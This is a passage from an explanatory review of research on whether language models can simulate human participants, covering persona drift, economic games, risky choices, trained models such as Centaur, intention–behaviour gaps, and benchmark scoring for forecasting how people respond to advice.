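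The three models were cheap and already old when the paper appeared, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about the best current models. The warning about the method is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what developers can learn from a control group, and because two other international experiments also found no consistent link between realism and accurate estimates of effects.

### Training on past experiments

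Training a model on past experiments might help it predict new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 openly available experiments. CVS Health gives matching totals for the data behind its simulated customers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used the dataset to train SOCRATES, the model mentioned earlier in connection with digital twins, which showed a 26% improvement on unseen studies. That figure was 36% in an earlier abstract. SOCRATES also beat GPT-4o by 13%, although it is fairly small, with 14 billion parameters.

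The improvement was much larger, at 71%, when the training data included some conditions of an experiment and the model predicted the others. This result may be more useful for advice, because a developer with ten versions of a reminder could try four on real patients, train the model on their responses, and simulate the other six.

These percentages measure how closely the simulated answers match the spread of human answers within each condition. Given Li and Ji's results, a closer match may not mean a more accurate estimate of the difference between conditions. Training on past experiments helps most when the new message resembles the old ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, cited in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), analyzed when simulated outcomes can replace human ones in estimating effects and concluded that novel interventions still require human evidence.

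### Who responds

Ashokkumar's team found that GPT-4 generally predicted effects well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. But predicting the effect within each group is easier than predicting which group will respond more. If most messages affect men and women about equally, a model that ignores sex will be accurate for both but will miss the rare message that helps one and harms the other.

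Experimenters call this kind of difference an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The 47% is a rough guide to how well a model predicts differences between people, because some interactions are between two features of a situation. Still, in the earlier example, the developer who wants to find the 75 people harmed by following the advice is looking for an interaction.

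In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict changes in individuals' views. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic, then gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models simulated the same people, using their demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual starting opinions.

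Five of the six models ended up close to the human opinions on average, but they made large errors for individuals. GPT-5-mini's average was off by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, the smallest error of the six, but its typical error for one person was 0.82 points, the second largest. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest typical error for one person, at 0.64 points.

Real people mostly kept their original opinion, and the few who changed it often changed it a lot. Simulated people changed theirs more often, but usually by a single point. These patterns lead to very different predictions of how many people will follow advice. If a message completely persuades ten patients out of a hundred to take a tablet, ten will take it, but if it makes all hundred slightly more favourable, perhaps none will.

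The models' rankings of the comments had almost no relationship to those of the people they simulated. This doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-4's success at ranking interventions, because that success concerned average effects across large groups. The participants in this study disagreed so much that no comment was clearly the most convincing. The simulated people agreed with one another far more, so the simulations didn't reflect that persuasiveness depended mostly on the reader rather than the comment.

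Without people's real starting opinions, all six models failed to predict their final views. Removing the demographic details and personality scores had no consistent effect on accuracy in the three models Pohl and colleagues tested this way. Those traits had little relationship to how people changed their minds. A developer simulating reactions to a blood-pressure adviser would therefore do better to ask real patients what they already think about tablets than to collect more facts about their age and education.

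Other studies suggest that simulated people are too easily influenced. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The 12 models generally changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of them followed others' views more closely. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Simulated participants moved towards the advice far more readily than real ones and rarely kept their first answer. If simulated patients do the same, almost any adviser will appear influential in a simulation.

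### When the message changes the person

All of these errors concern how a simulated person reacts. The problem that Lin and colleagues call *user drift* concerns who is reacting, as in their example of the two health coaches. They write the difference between a real trial and a simulated one as two averages. In simplified notation, where *k* is a kind of person who fits the persona prompt:

> real trial: average outcome = sum over k of [ P(k given the persona) × E(outcome for k after the message) ]
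>
> simulation: average outcome = sum over k of [ P(k given the persona **and the message**) × E(outcome for k after the message) ]

The extra condition in the simulation can create an effect where there is none. Suppose the persona is a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure. One message warns him about heart attacks, and the other gives general advice about health. Men whose fathers had heart attacks take their tablets 80% of the time and other men 40% of the time, whichever message they read, so the true effect of the warning is zero. But in the text the model learned from, doctors give such warnings more often to men with a family history. The model therefore imagines a man with that history in 45% of the sessions with the warning and in 30% of the sessions with general advice:

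> with the warning: 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 40% = 58%
>
> with general advice: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 40% = 52%

The simulation shows the warning raising adherence by 6 percentage points, although it changed nobody's behaviour.

A developer can detect this by asking the simulated men in both arms whether their fathers had heart attacks, which no message can change. Epidemiologists call such a question a *negative control outcome*. Lin and colleagues ask it in a separate branch of the conversation so that it can't influence the main answer, and measure the difference between the arms with the total variation distance:

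> distance = ½ × sum over possible answers of | share giving the answer in arm 1 − share giving it in arm 2 |

In this example, the distance is ½ × (|0.45 − 0.30| + |0.55 − 0.70|) = 0.15. The distance is 0 when the answers are distributed identically in both arms and 1 when the arms have no answers in common. Small samples produce some distance by chance. With 30 answers in each arm and a true share of 30% in both, it would average about 0.09. A developer should therefore run the same message twice to see how large a distance chance alone can produce.

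Lin and colleagues applied the check to political survey questions preceded by a leading statement, and to conversations in which an assistant praised or criticized a book or film. The personas specified only age and sex. The drift, measured by traits such as citizenship and political party, varied greatly between models. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little. Lin and colleagues had expected this because drift comes from a model's skill at inferring what a speaker is like, so more capable models may drift more.

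To reduce the drift, they asked the simulated people in both arms about another trait, picked one of the answers at random and added it to the persona for both arms. Then they reran the experiment and repeated the process with more traits. On the political questions, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion usually reduced it, and so did adding answers to questions closely related to the experiment. The estimated treatment effects changed during the early rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

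The check depends on choosing a good question. The arms can match on a trait that has little to do with the main outcome and still contain different people. And if the message could affect the answer, a difference between the arms doesn't show that the people in them differed to begin with. For example, Lin and colleagues asked simulated readers whether they had heard of the book before, but a real reader's answer might change after several minutes of discussing it. Some models also refused to answer personal questions, which can hide the drift.

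A simulation with no drift can still get the effect wrong, because the check only shows that both arms contain the same people. On the political questions, Gemini 3 Flash's estimated effect settled at zero. Lin and colleagues think the most likely reason is Google's training for neutrality on sensitive topics, in which case the answers were Gemini's rather than those of the people it was simulating.

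## Simulated choices in economic experiments

Economists often study people by giving them a choice with fixed rules and paying them according to what they choose. These experiments test more than opinion, because someone who says in a survey that fairness matters may still keep the money. Because the payoffs are explicit, researchers can also work out what a perfectly calculating player would do and check whether a simulated person behaves more like that player or more like a human. However, the simulated person does not receive the money it reads about.

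### The first simulated subjects

Economic theory has long relied on *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who calculates the best available option and takes it. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed a counterpart, *Homo silicus*, a language model whose choices a researcher observes after assigning it money, preferences and information. They saw it as a cheap way to find ideas worth testing on people, not as a replacement for testing them on people. Their first draft used GPT-3, and a 2026 revision uses newer models.

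One simulation repeats a 1986 survey in which about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. GPT-4 simulated people with political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. The simulated people generally judged larger price rises less fair, and those on the right were more tolerant of price rises. But for about half the combinations of political view and price, all 100 simulated people gave the same answer.

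The models did worse in dictator games, in which one player decides how much money each of two players gets. Four models given no persona chose quite differently from the original participants. The models mostly followed instructions to care only about fairness, the total payout or their own payout, so Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of these three types that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. Across the four models, such mixtures roughly halved the squared error in two-stage games that had not been used to choose the mixtures.

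Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated whole experiments by changing the participants' names. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The most capable model they tried on this game almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less, much as people do. Smaller models' decisions depended little on the size of the offer.

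Aher and colleagues also asked simulated people to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses at such things vary widely, but most of the people simulated by some newer models gave exactly the right answer, 660°C. The researchers called this *hyper-accuracy distortion* and suspected that it came from training models to be truthful, because the earlier GPT models didn't show it. The same distortion may explain why the simulated patients in the Oxford study recognised good medical advice too readily.

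### The 11–20 money request game

In 2012, the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game that shows how far ahead people think. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 more shekels.

A player who ignores the opponent asks for 20, the largest guaranteed amount. Anyone who expects this should ask for 19, which earns 19 + 20 = 39. Anyone who expects 19 should ask for 18 and earn 38, and the same reasoning continues down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20. Economists call the number of steps down from 20 a player's *level*, so 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1 and 17 is level 3.

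When the other player's choice is uncertain, the value of a request is:

> expected payoff from asking for x = x + 20 × P(the other player asks for x + 1)

In the game's equilibrium, players choose at random in proportions that leave nobody able to do better by changing. Every request from 15 to 20 then earns 20 shekels on average. For example, asking for 17 earns 17 + 20 × 0.15 = 20. Arad and Rubinstein's students played differently, as the percentages given by Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, show:

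| Shekels requested | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 108 students | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Language models' choices in this game differ from people's. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran eight models 1,000 times each. The more advanced models' requests were mostly 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's were spread more widely than people's. Manning and Horton later found that GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of runs.

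Gao and colleagues gave the models the demographic details of 143 real participants, but this didn't make the models' choices more varied or more human. Changing the language of the prompt altered some models' choices, although the rules were the same. Only GPT-4o, after further training on the published human answers, produced a distribution of choices that was not statistically distinguishable from the students'. Because this training requires human answers, it is little help in forecasting choices before those answers exist.

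These errors can make advice look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests the advice to ask for 18 against opponents played by GPT-4o. The expected payoff is 18 + 20 × 0.87 = 35.4 shekels, which is 15.4 more than the safe request earns. Against the real students, the same advice would earn 18 + 20 × 0.12 = 20.4 shekels, only 0.4 more than the safe request. The best advice would have been to ask for 17, which earns 23 against the students.

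### Newer models and deeper reasoning

Newer models can reason much further ahead. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) gave four of them an altered game in which players ask for 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent and 8 for exactly one less. They told each model how many steps ahead its opponent was thinking, so that the right reply required one to ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right 49% of the time and the other three about 90%. All four were within one step at least 95% of the time. Earlier experiments with similar games were designed for people, who reason about four steps ahead at most.

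The models were less accurate when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. They still did well in the altered 11–20 game, but in a bargaining game they were right less than 3% of the time. When the moves came from an opponent who wasn't thinking strategically, they tended to reason several steps too far. Zhang and Sarkar tested the models' ability and didn't ask them to imitate people, so the results can't show how many steps a model would take when playing an ordinary person.

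The beauty contest game allows a more direct comparison. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, someone who expects 33 should choose 22, and so on towards zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a comparison in which leading models chose about 18 and people about 37.

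The 2024 models took fewer steps of reasoning than people in the 11–20 game, while leading models took more than people in the beauty contest. A developer therefore can't fix both errors with a single instruction to think more or to think less.

Models may also fail to learn from other players as people do. Teo simulated a ten-round game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. People typically contribute about half their money at first, then gradually give less. Contributions by Qwen 2.5 models, which are fairly small and old, stayed level or rose. A simulator with this fault could overestimate how long people will follow advice that works only if others cooperate.

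### Risky choices

Advice about medicine or money often involves risk, and people respond differently to odds they read about and odds they learn from experience. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 Americans on choices between two gambles. They used three pairs of gambles as the basis for these choices, similar to classic ones but not copied from them. They either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes from which the reader had to infer the odds. They also changed the order of the gambles, presented them as gains or losses, and had the models choose with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one.

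The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made choices that had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with choices based on average payoffs. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

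Neither conversational nor reasoning models closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, came closest of the leading models, with a correlation of only 0.42. Conversational models were generally a little more human-like than reasoning models, but they were more easily swayed than people by the order of the gambles and by whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Making a simulated person less rational therefore doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

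Replacing stated odds with past outcomes made all the leading models choose more like people. The shift was large for conversational models and smaller for reasoning models. But people's choices also moved closer to the calculator's, which Ge and colleagues think probably explains why the reasoning models became more human-like.

An adviser might tell a patient that 3 in 100 people get a side effect, while the patient remembers taking the tablets for six months without one. A developer who tested a simulator only on choices with stated odds wouldn't know how well it predicts that patient's reaction.

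Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for ranking models, and Ge and colleagues picked pairs on which people's choices were likely to differ from what calculation would recommend. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Still, the split between the two groups is a good reason not to assume that the model best at mathematics will also be best at simulating people.

### Training on ten million choices

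A developer can train a model on human choices instead of prompting it to act human. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They described every experiment in words and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each participant did next. The resulting model, Centaur, is the one that made poor digital twins in the Columbia study.

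They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, then also tested the models on experiments that differed from those in the training data. Their score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made. The table converts these scores back into typical probabilities, so higher is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
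|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems, a subject not in the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

The new cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment, so it had learned something that carries over to other tasks.

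In these tests, though, Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same experiment before predicting the next one. Simulating somebody from the start is harder, because the model has to build on its own earlier guesses. Binz and colleagues tried this in three experiments and found that the simulated people behaved much like real ones and varied in similar ways. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated prediction and simulation separately in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and, as their title indicates, judged that Centaur was not yet good enough as a synthetic participant. Gao and colleagues found that Centaur's choices in the 11–20 game were varied but still unlike people's.

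Other critics dispute what Centaur models. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without any of the mental processes that produce it, and would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. This objection matters more for a theory of the mind than for a forecasting tool. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) raises one that is more relevant to forecasting. It argues that Centaur reads a story about an experiment and predicts how it continues, rather than taking part, so it can capture only the patterns that remain in the written description. For example, a written record of a patient's choices may not mention that the patient was exhausted when making them.

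Centaur may still be useful for finding ideas to test on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The paper then tested the theories on ten human experiments that were not used to develop them, and reports that such theories can generalise to people.

### Remembered experiments and altered ones

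The ultimatum game and the beauty contest appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may reproduce their results from memory. When Gao and colleagues asked models to write out the instructions for the beauty contest, the models succeeded 75–100% of the time. Almost all of them failed every time when asked for the instructions for the 11–20 game.

Suppose a model that simulates people well has a 90% chance of reproducing a classic result, and so does a model that has only memorised it. A successful replication then doesn't help distinguish good simulation from memorisation. If the researcher alters the experiment so that the memorising model would succeed only 20% of the time, while the good simulator would still succeed 90% of the time, a success is evidence of good simulation because it is 4.5 times as likely from the good simulator.

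Training on an experiment doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce its results either. The dictator games were almost certainly in the training data of the models that Horton and colleagues used, but without personas, those models still failed to match people's choices.

The alteration has to be substantial. Horton and colleagues translated the snow-shovel question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty other versions, ten of them designed to produce different answers. Simulated people on the right remained more tolerant of price rises in nearly every case. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the snow-shovel example, but a model that had only learned that conservatives favour free markets would produce it too. Also, no one asked real people the new questions.

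A better test is to change the game in a way that changes people's choices. Arad and Rubinstein ran a version of their game in which asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but 47% of students asked for 19, compared with 12% in the original. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their choices. Zhang and Sarkar cite a related finding by Georgousis and colleagues that models kept playing the well-known strategy after new payoffs changed the equilibrium.

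Manning and Horton used altered games to build a better simulator. They wrote ten prompts for GPT-4o, most of them describing how many steps ahead a person thinks, and found the mixture of prompts that best matched the students' choices in the original game. For comparison, they fitted a mixture of simulated people who each always picked a particular number. This second mixture matched the students' choices perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on two altered versions of the game, where the mixture of prompts reduced the mismatch with people by 84% and 71%.

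They then generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did. Because the sample was random, the result should hold on average across the whole collection of games, most of which nobody has played. It doesn't extend to games outside the collection, let alone to conversations with an adviser. But it is good evidence that a simulator can predict unfamiliar choices when its designers know what drives those choices and have some human data to start from.

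### Too rational to need advice

Excessive rationality, which the Columbia team also found in digital twins, could make a simulator mispredict the effects of advice even if it interpreted the advice correctly. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied systems that assign people to schools or jobs according to their ranked preferences. In the standard system, applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but many people still misreport them. Language models acting for applicants ranked their choices honestly far more often than people do. A developer who used these models to test advice to rank honestly would find few simulated applicants who needed it.

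The same can happen with saving. Suppose an employer adds to its workers' pension contributions, and joining the scheme is worth $1,000 to each worker. Without advice, 50% of real workers join, and with advice 60% do, so the advice is worth an average of $100 per worker. If 95% of simulated workers join without advice and 97% with it, the advice appears to be worth only $20 per worker. The simulation could also miss the harm done by bad advice. If the adviser recommends a fund with very high fees, simulated workers may calculate the fees and refuse, while some real workers follow the advice.

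A simulation can err in either direction when predicting insurance choices. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost its owner $200,000. The average loss is $2,000 a year, and cover costs $2,600. A model that maximises its average payoff would decline the cover, though many homeowners would sensibly pay to avoid ruin. The simulation would predict that people ignore good advice to insure.

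Suppose a shop sells a $60 warranty on a phone that has a 5% chance of needing a $400 repair. On average, the warranty costs $40 more than it returns. If 40% of real customers would buy it and an adviser talks half of them out of it, the advice saves an average of $8 per customer. Simulated customers who calculate the odds would never buy it, so the forecast saving is zero.

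## Whether stated intentions match later actions

In most economic experiments, people choose on the spot and the experimenter pays them straight away. But someone who accepts advice about blood pressure has to act on it every morning from then on. Few tests of simulators cover this later behavior. Researchers mostly score simulated people on what they say they think or intend, so a simulator can score well without predicting what anyone does.

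### How far behaviour follows intention

People don't always do what they intend to do, which psychologists call the *intention–behaviour gap*. Still, Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies. Part of that correlation may arise because people who already exercise also intend to continue.

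*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. In all of them, the treatment strengthened people's intentions, and the experimenters then measured behaviour. Conner and Norman also describe two later reviews of the same kind, by Rhodes and Dickau and by McDermott and colleagues. Each effect in the table is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation.

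| | Experiments | Effect on intention | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, many behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, physical activity and diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If 500 of 1,000 patients firmly intend to take their tablets every day and 500 actually do, a message with Webb and Sheeran's average effects would raise the number who intend to about 745 but the number who do to only about 640, assuming intention and behaviour both follow bell curves. A simulator that predicted intentions perfectly would forecast about 245 extra patients taking their tablets, when the actual increase would be about 140. If it also doubled the effect on intentions, as GPT-4 roughly did with the effects in the 70 survey experiments, the error would be even larger.

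The gap between changes in intention and changes in behaviour varies, so a developer can't correct for it by scaling every prediction down by the same proportion. Behaviour changed by about a third as much as intention in Rhodes and Dickau's review and by almost two-thirds as much in McDermott and colleagues'. In Webb and Sheeran's data, changing intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over the behaviour or it was likely to be a habit. Sheeran and Webb's review *The Intention-Behavior Gap* also concludes that changing someone's intentions doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

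Treatments can also change behaviour without changing intentions. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran found 15 other experiments with almost no effect on intention (0.07) but a small effect on behaviour (0.20). A reminder to take a tablet may work like this, since many people who forget their tablets already intend to take them. CVS Health tested reminders in simulation by looking for stronger intent to refill a prescription, so its tests could miss a reminder that works.

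The gap between intentions and actions also differs between people. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time, and at 0.27 among those whose intentions were less stable. Several other studies found a weaker link between intentions and health behaviour among people in more deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. If a simulator has everyone act on their intentions equally often, its forecasts will probably be too optimistic for poorer patients.

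### What people reported doing after advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, checked whether people followed an AI's advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem in their chosen area or, in the control group, about a hobby or interest. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

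Of the people who had discussed a problem with the model, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The model also gave advice to the control group when they talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

Luettgau and colleagues tested eight versions of the adviser, varying whether its prompt emphasised safety, whether the prompt included a request for concrete steps, and whether the model had access to the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. Only this last change, personalisation, reliably affected adherence, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect could be larger for commercial assistants that retain months of conversations.

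People also seemed willing to follow advice on serious matters. They were most likely to follow it when their problem was of intermediate severity and least likely when they rated their problem as very severe, though adherence was still 62% in that group. The researchers also used a language model to rate the stakes of the advice, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it would be to follow. They found no clear relationship between stakes and adherence, and people followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

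The advice was mostly sound, and a filter replaced the few messages it judged harmful. The trial therefore can't show how often people would follow dangerous advice.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies, which the control group did. The well-being score combined answers to health and mood questionnaires and was measured roughly in standard deviations. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where each group started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Personalised advice led to slightly higher well-being at follow-up than unpersonalised advice, but no higher than in the control group.

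People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. But the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows advice, or who reports following it.

Advice could still harm a minority of people even if its average effect is near zero. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this using short questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and found that a similar share of each group, about 6–8%, got markedly worse. But the control group had only about 250 people. If personal advice had raised the rate from 6% to 8%, harming 20 more people in every 1,000, the researchers could easily have missed it in a trial of this size.

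#### What the adherence figures leave out

The adherence figures are self-reported. People may misremember what they did, or say they followed the advice because that seems like the right answer. If, in each group, a fifth of those who ignored the advice claimed to have followed it, the true rates would be about 70% and 49%, and the gap would be 20 points instead of 16. But if people who had discussed a serious problem felt more pressure to claim they had acted, the true gap could be smaller than reported.

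The gap also doesn't measure how advice affects any particular action, because the two groups received different advice. If the model tells someone to ask for a pay rise and they do, they may have been planning to ask anyway. The researchers can't use the control group to estimate how many similar people would have asked without that advice, because its members were talking about gardening or chess. The comparison of well-being avoids this problem because the researchers measured well-being the same way for everyone.

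A simulation of this trial would need to predict the whole pattern, including high adherence, a small effect of personalisation, little sensitivity to stakes and no lasting gain in well-being. Predicting individuals would be harder, and a simulator could be correct for 75.6% of the people in the advice groups just by predicting that everyone followed the advice.

Stated intentions would still be useful in such a simulation, because people who said right after the conversation that they meant to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. People who found the advice surprising, religious people, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to report following it. A simulator could try to reproduce these differences.

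### What 90% can mean

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated consumers reached 90% of human test–retest reliability, but this high score measures only intentions. The team, from Colgate-Palmolive and the data consultancy PyMC Labs, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product.

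When the researchers asked GPT-4o to play these consumers and rate how likely they were to buy from 1 to 5, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Letting the model answer in its own words worked better. A second model then measured how close each answer was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each rating from very unlikely to very likely to buy. The method gave more probability to the ratings whose statements were closer to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the simulated and human distributions of ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88.

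The 90% describes how well the simulator identified which products people were more inclined to buy:

> score = (correlation between simulated and human product averages) / (correlation between the averages of two halves of the human sample)

Maier and colleagues randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and used the correlation between the halves as the best result a simulator could achieve. They didn't ask the same people twice, as the word "retest" might suggest.

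A simulator can correlate with one half of the sample more strongly than the other half does, because random error in each half lowers the correlation between them. Similarly, a digital twin can predict people's answers better than they repeat them. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.64. A simulator that predicted every product's true average exactly would correlate with one half at √0.64, or 0.80, and would score 0.80/0.64, or 125%. A score of 90% would then mean a correlation of about 0.58, which is 72% of the best possible.

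LightGBM, a standard statistical method, scored 65% on half of the surveys after training on the other half, compared with 88% for the simulator. However, the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the simulator may do worse on others.

In another test, the demographic details were removed from the prompts. The distribution of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings moved closer to that of the real participants, with similarity rising from 0.80 to 0.91, but its score for ranking products fell from 92% to 50%. Without a persona, the model seemed to rate almost every product highly, much as the participants did, but it was much worse at predicting which products they liked more.

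None of these figures involve a purchase, because the products were hypothetical. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully capture influences on real purchases, such as people's budgets. Likewise, a finding that simulated patients reproduced 90% of human reliability on intention to take a tablet would give a developer no evidence about how many tablets real patients take.

### Separate scores for attitudes and behaviour

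In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 models on SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 studies of online security and privacy. It scores simulated attitudes (four tests) and behaviour (11 tests) separately. The other 15 tests measure coherence, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing their data. Averaged over all 30 tests, the models scored from 50 to 64 out of 100. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company, and more reasoning didn't help.

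In the behaviour tests, simulated people read one of two versions of a situation and choose what to do. In one test, they decide whether to disclose sensitive information on either a casual-looking website or a professional-looking one. The real participants disclosed more on the casual site. To calculate the score, the researchers divide the rate of the behaviour in the condition where it should be more common by the rate in the other:

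> ratio of 1 or less: score = 50 × ratio
>
> ratio above 1: score = 50 + 50 × ln(ratio) / ln(100), up to a ratio of 100

| Simulated people who disclose, casual vs professional | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% vs 50% | 0.8 | 40 |
| 50% vs 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 60% vs 50% | 1.2 | 52 |
| 80% vs 40% | 2 | 58 |
| 100% vs 1% | 100 | 100 |

A simulator therefore scores 50 if changing the website has no effect. The score also doesn't depend on how large the effect was in real people. If 60% of them disclosed on the casual site and 50% on the professional one, a perfect simulator would score 52, while one in which nearly everyone changed their behaviour would score close to 100. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which means the behaviour was about 1.15 times as common in one condition as in the other. Li and colleagues highlight some behaviour scores above 95, but reaching 95 requires the behaviour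 to be about 63 times as common. A high score could therefore be a warning sign that the simulator exaggerates the effect, which matters for advice because the size of the effect can decide whether the advice does more good than harm.

The average score was 65.9 for attitudes and 56.1 for behaviour, but the scoring formulas differ too much to show that models simulate attitudes better. The effect of changing the prompts is more informative. When Li and colleagues told simulated people to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk, as people do in everyday life, behaviour scores rose by an average of 3 points across four models and attitude scores fell by almost 2.

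For one attitude question, people rate how far they agree that they are extremely motivated to keep their accounts safe. One simulated person gave the highest rating with the ordinary prompt but only 3 out of 5 with the new one, explaining that they balanced security against convenience. The lower rating may be closer to how people act, but real people tend to give more idealistic answers in questionnaires. The change in scores was small and varied between models, but it is still a reason for developers not to assume that the prompt that best reproduces patients' survey answers will also best predict their behaviour.

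Even the behaviour tests rely on a model's prediction of what a person would do in a described situation. The model discloses no private information of its own on a website, whereas many of the original participants had real information to protect.

### Predicting the next click

Online shopping provides a more direct test, because websites record what customers do. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tests whether models can predict a shopper's next action, such as a search or a click on a product, from everything the shopper has done so far in the session. It uses 31,865 sessions by 3,526 people. Models without special training couldn't predict these actions accurately, but fine-tuning them on shopping records made them substantially better.

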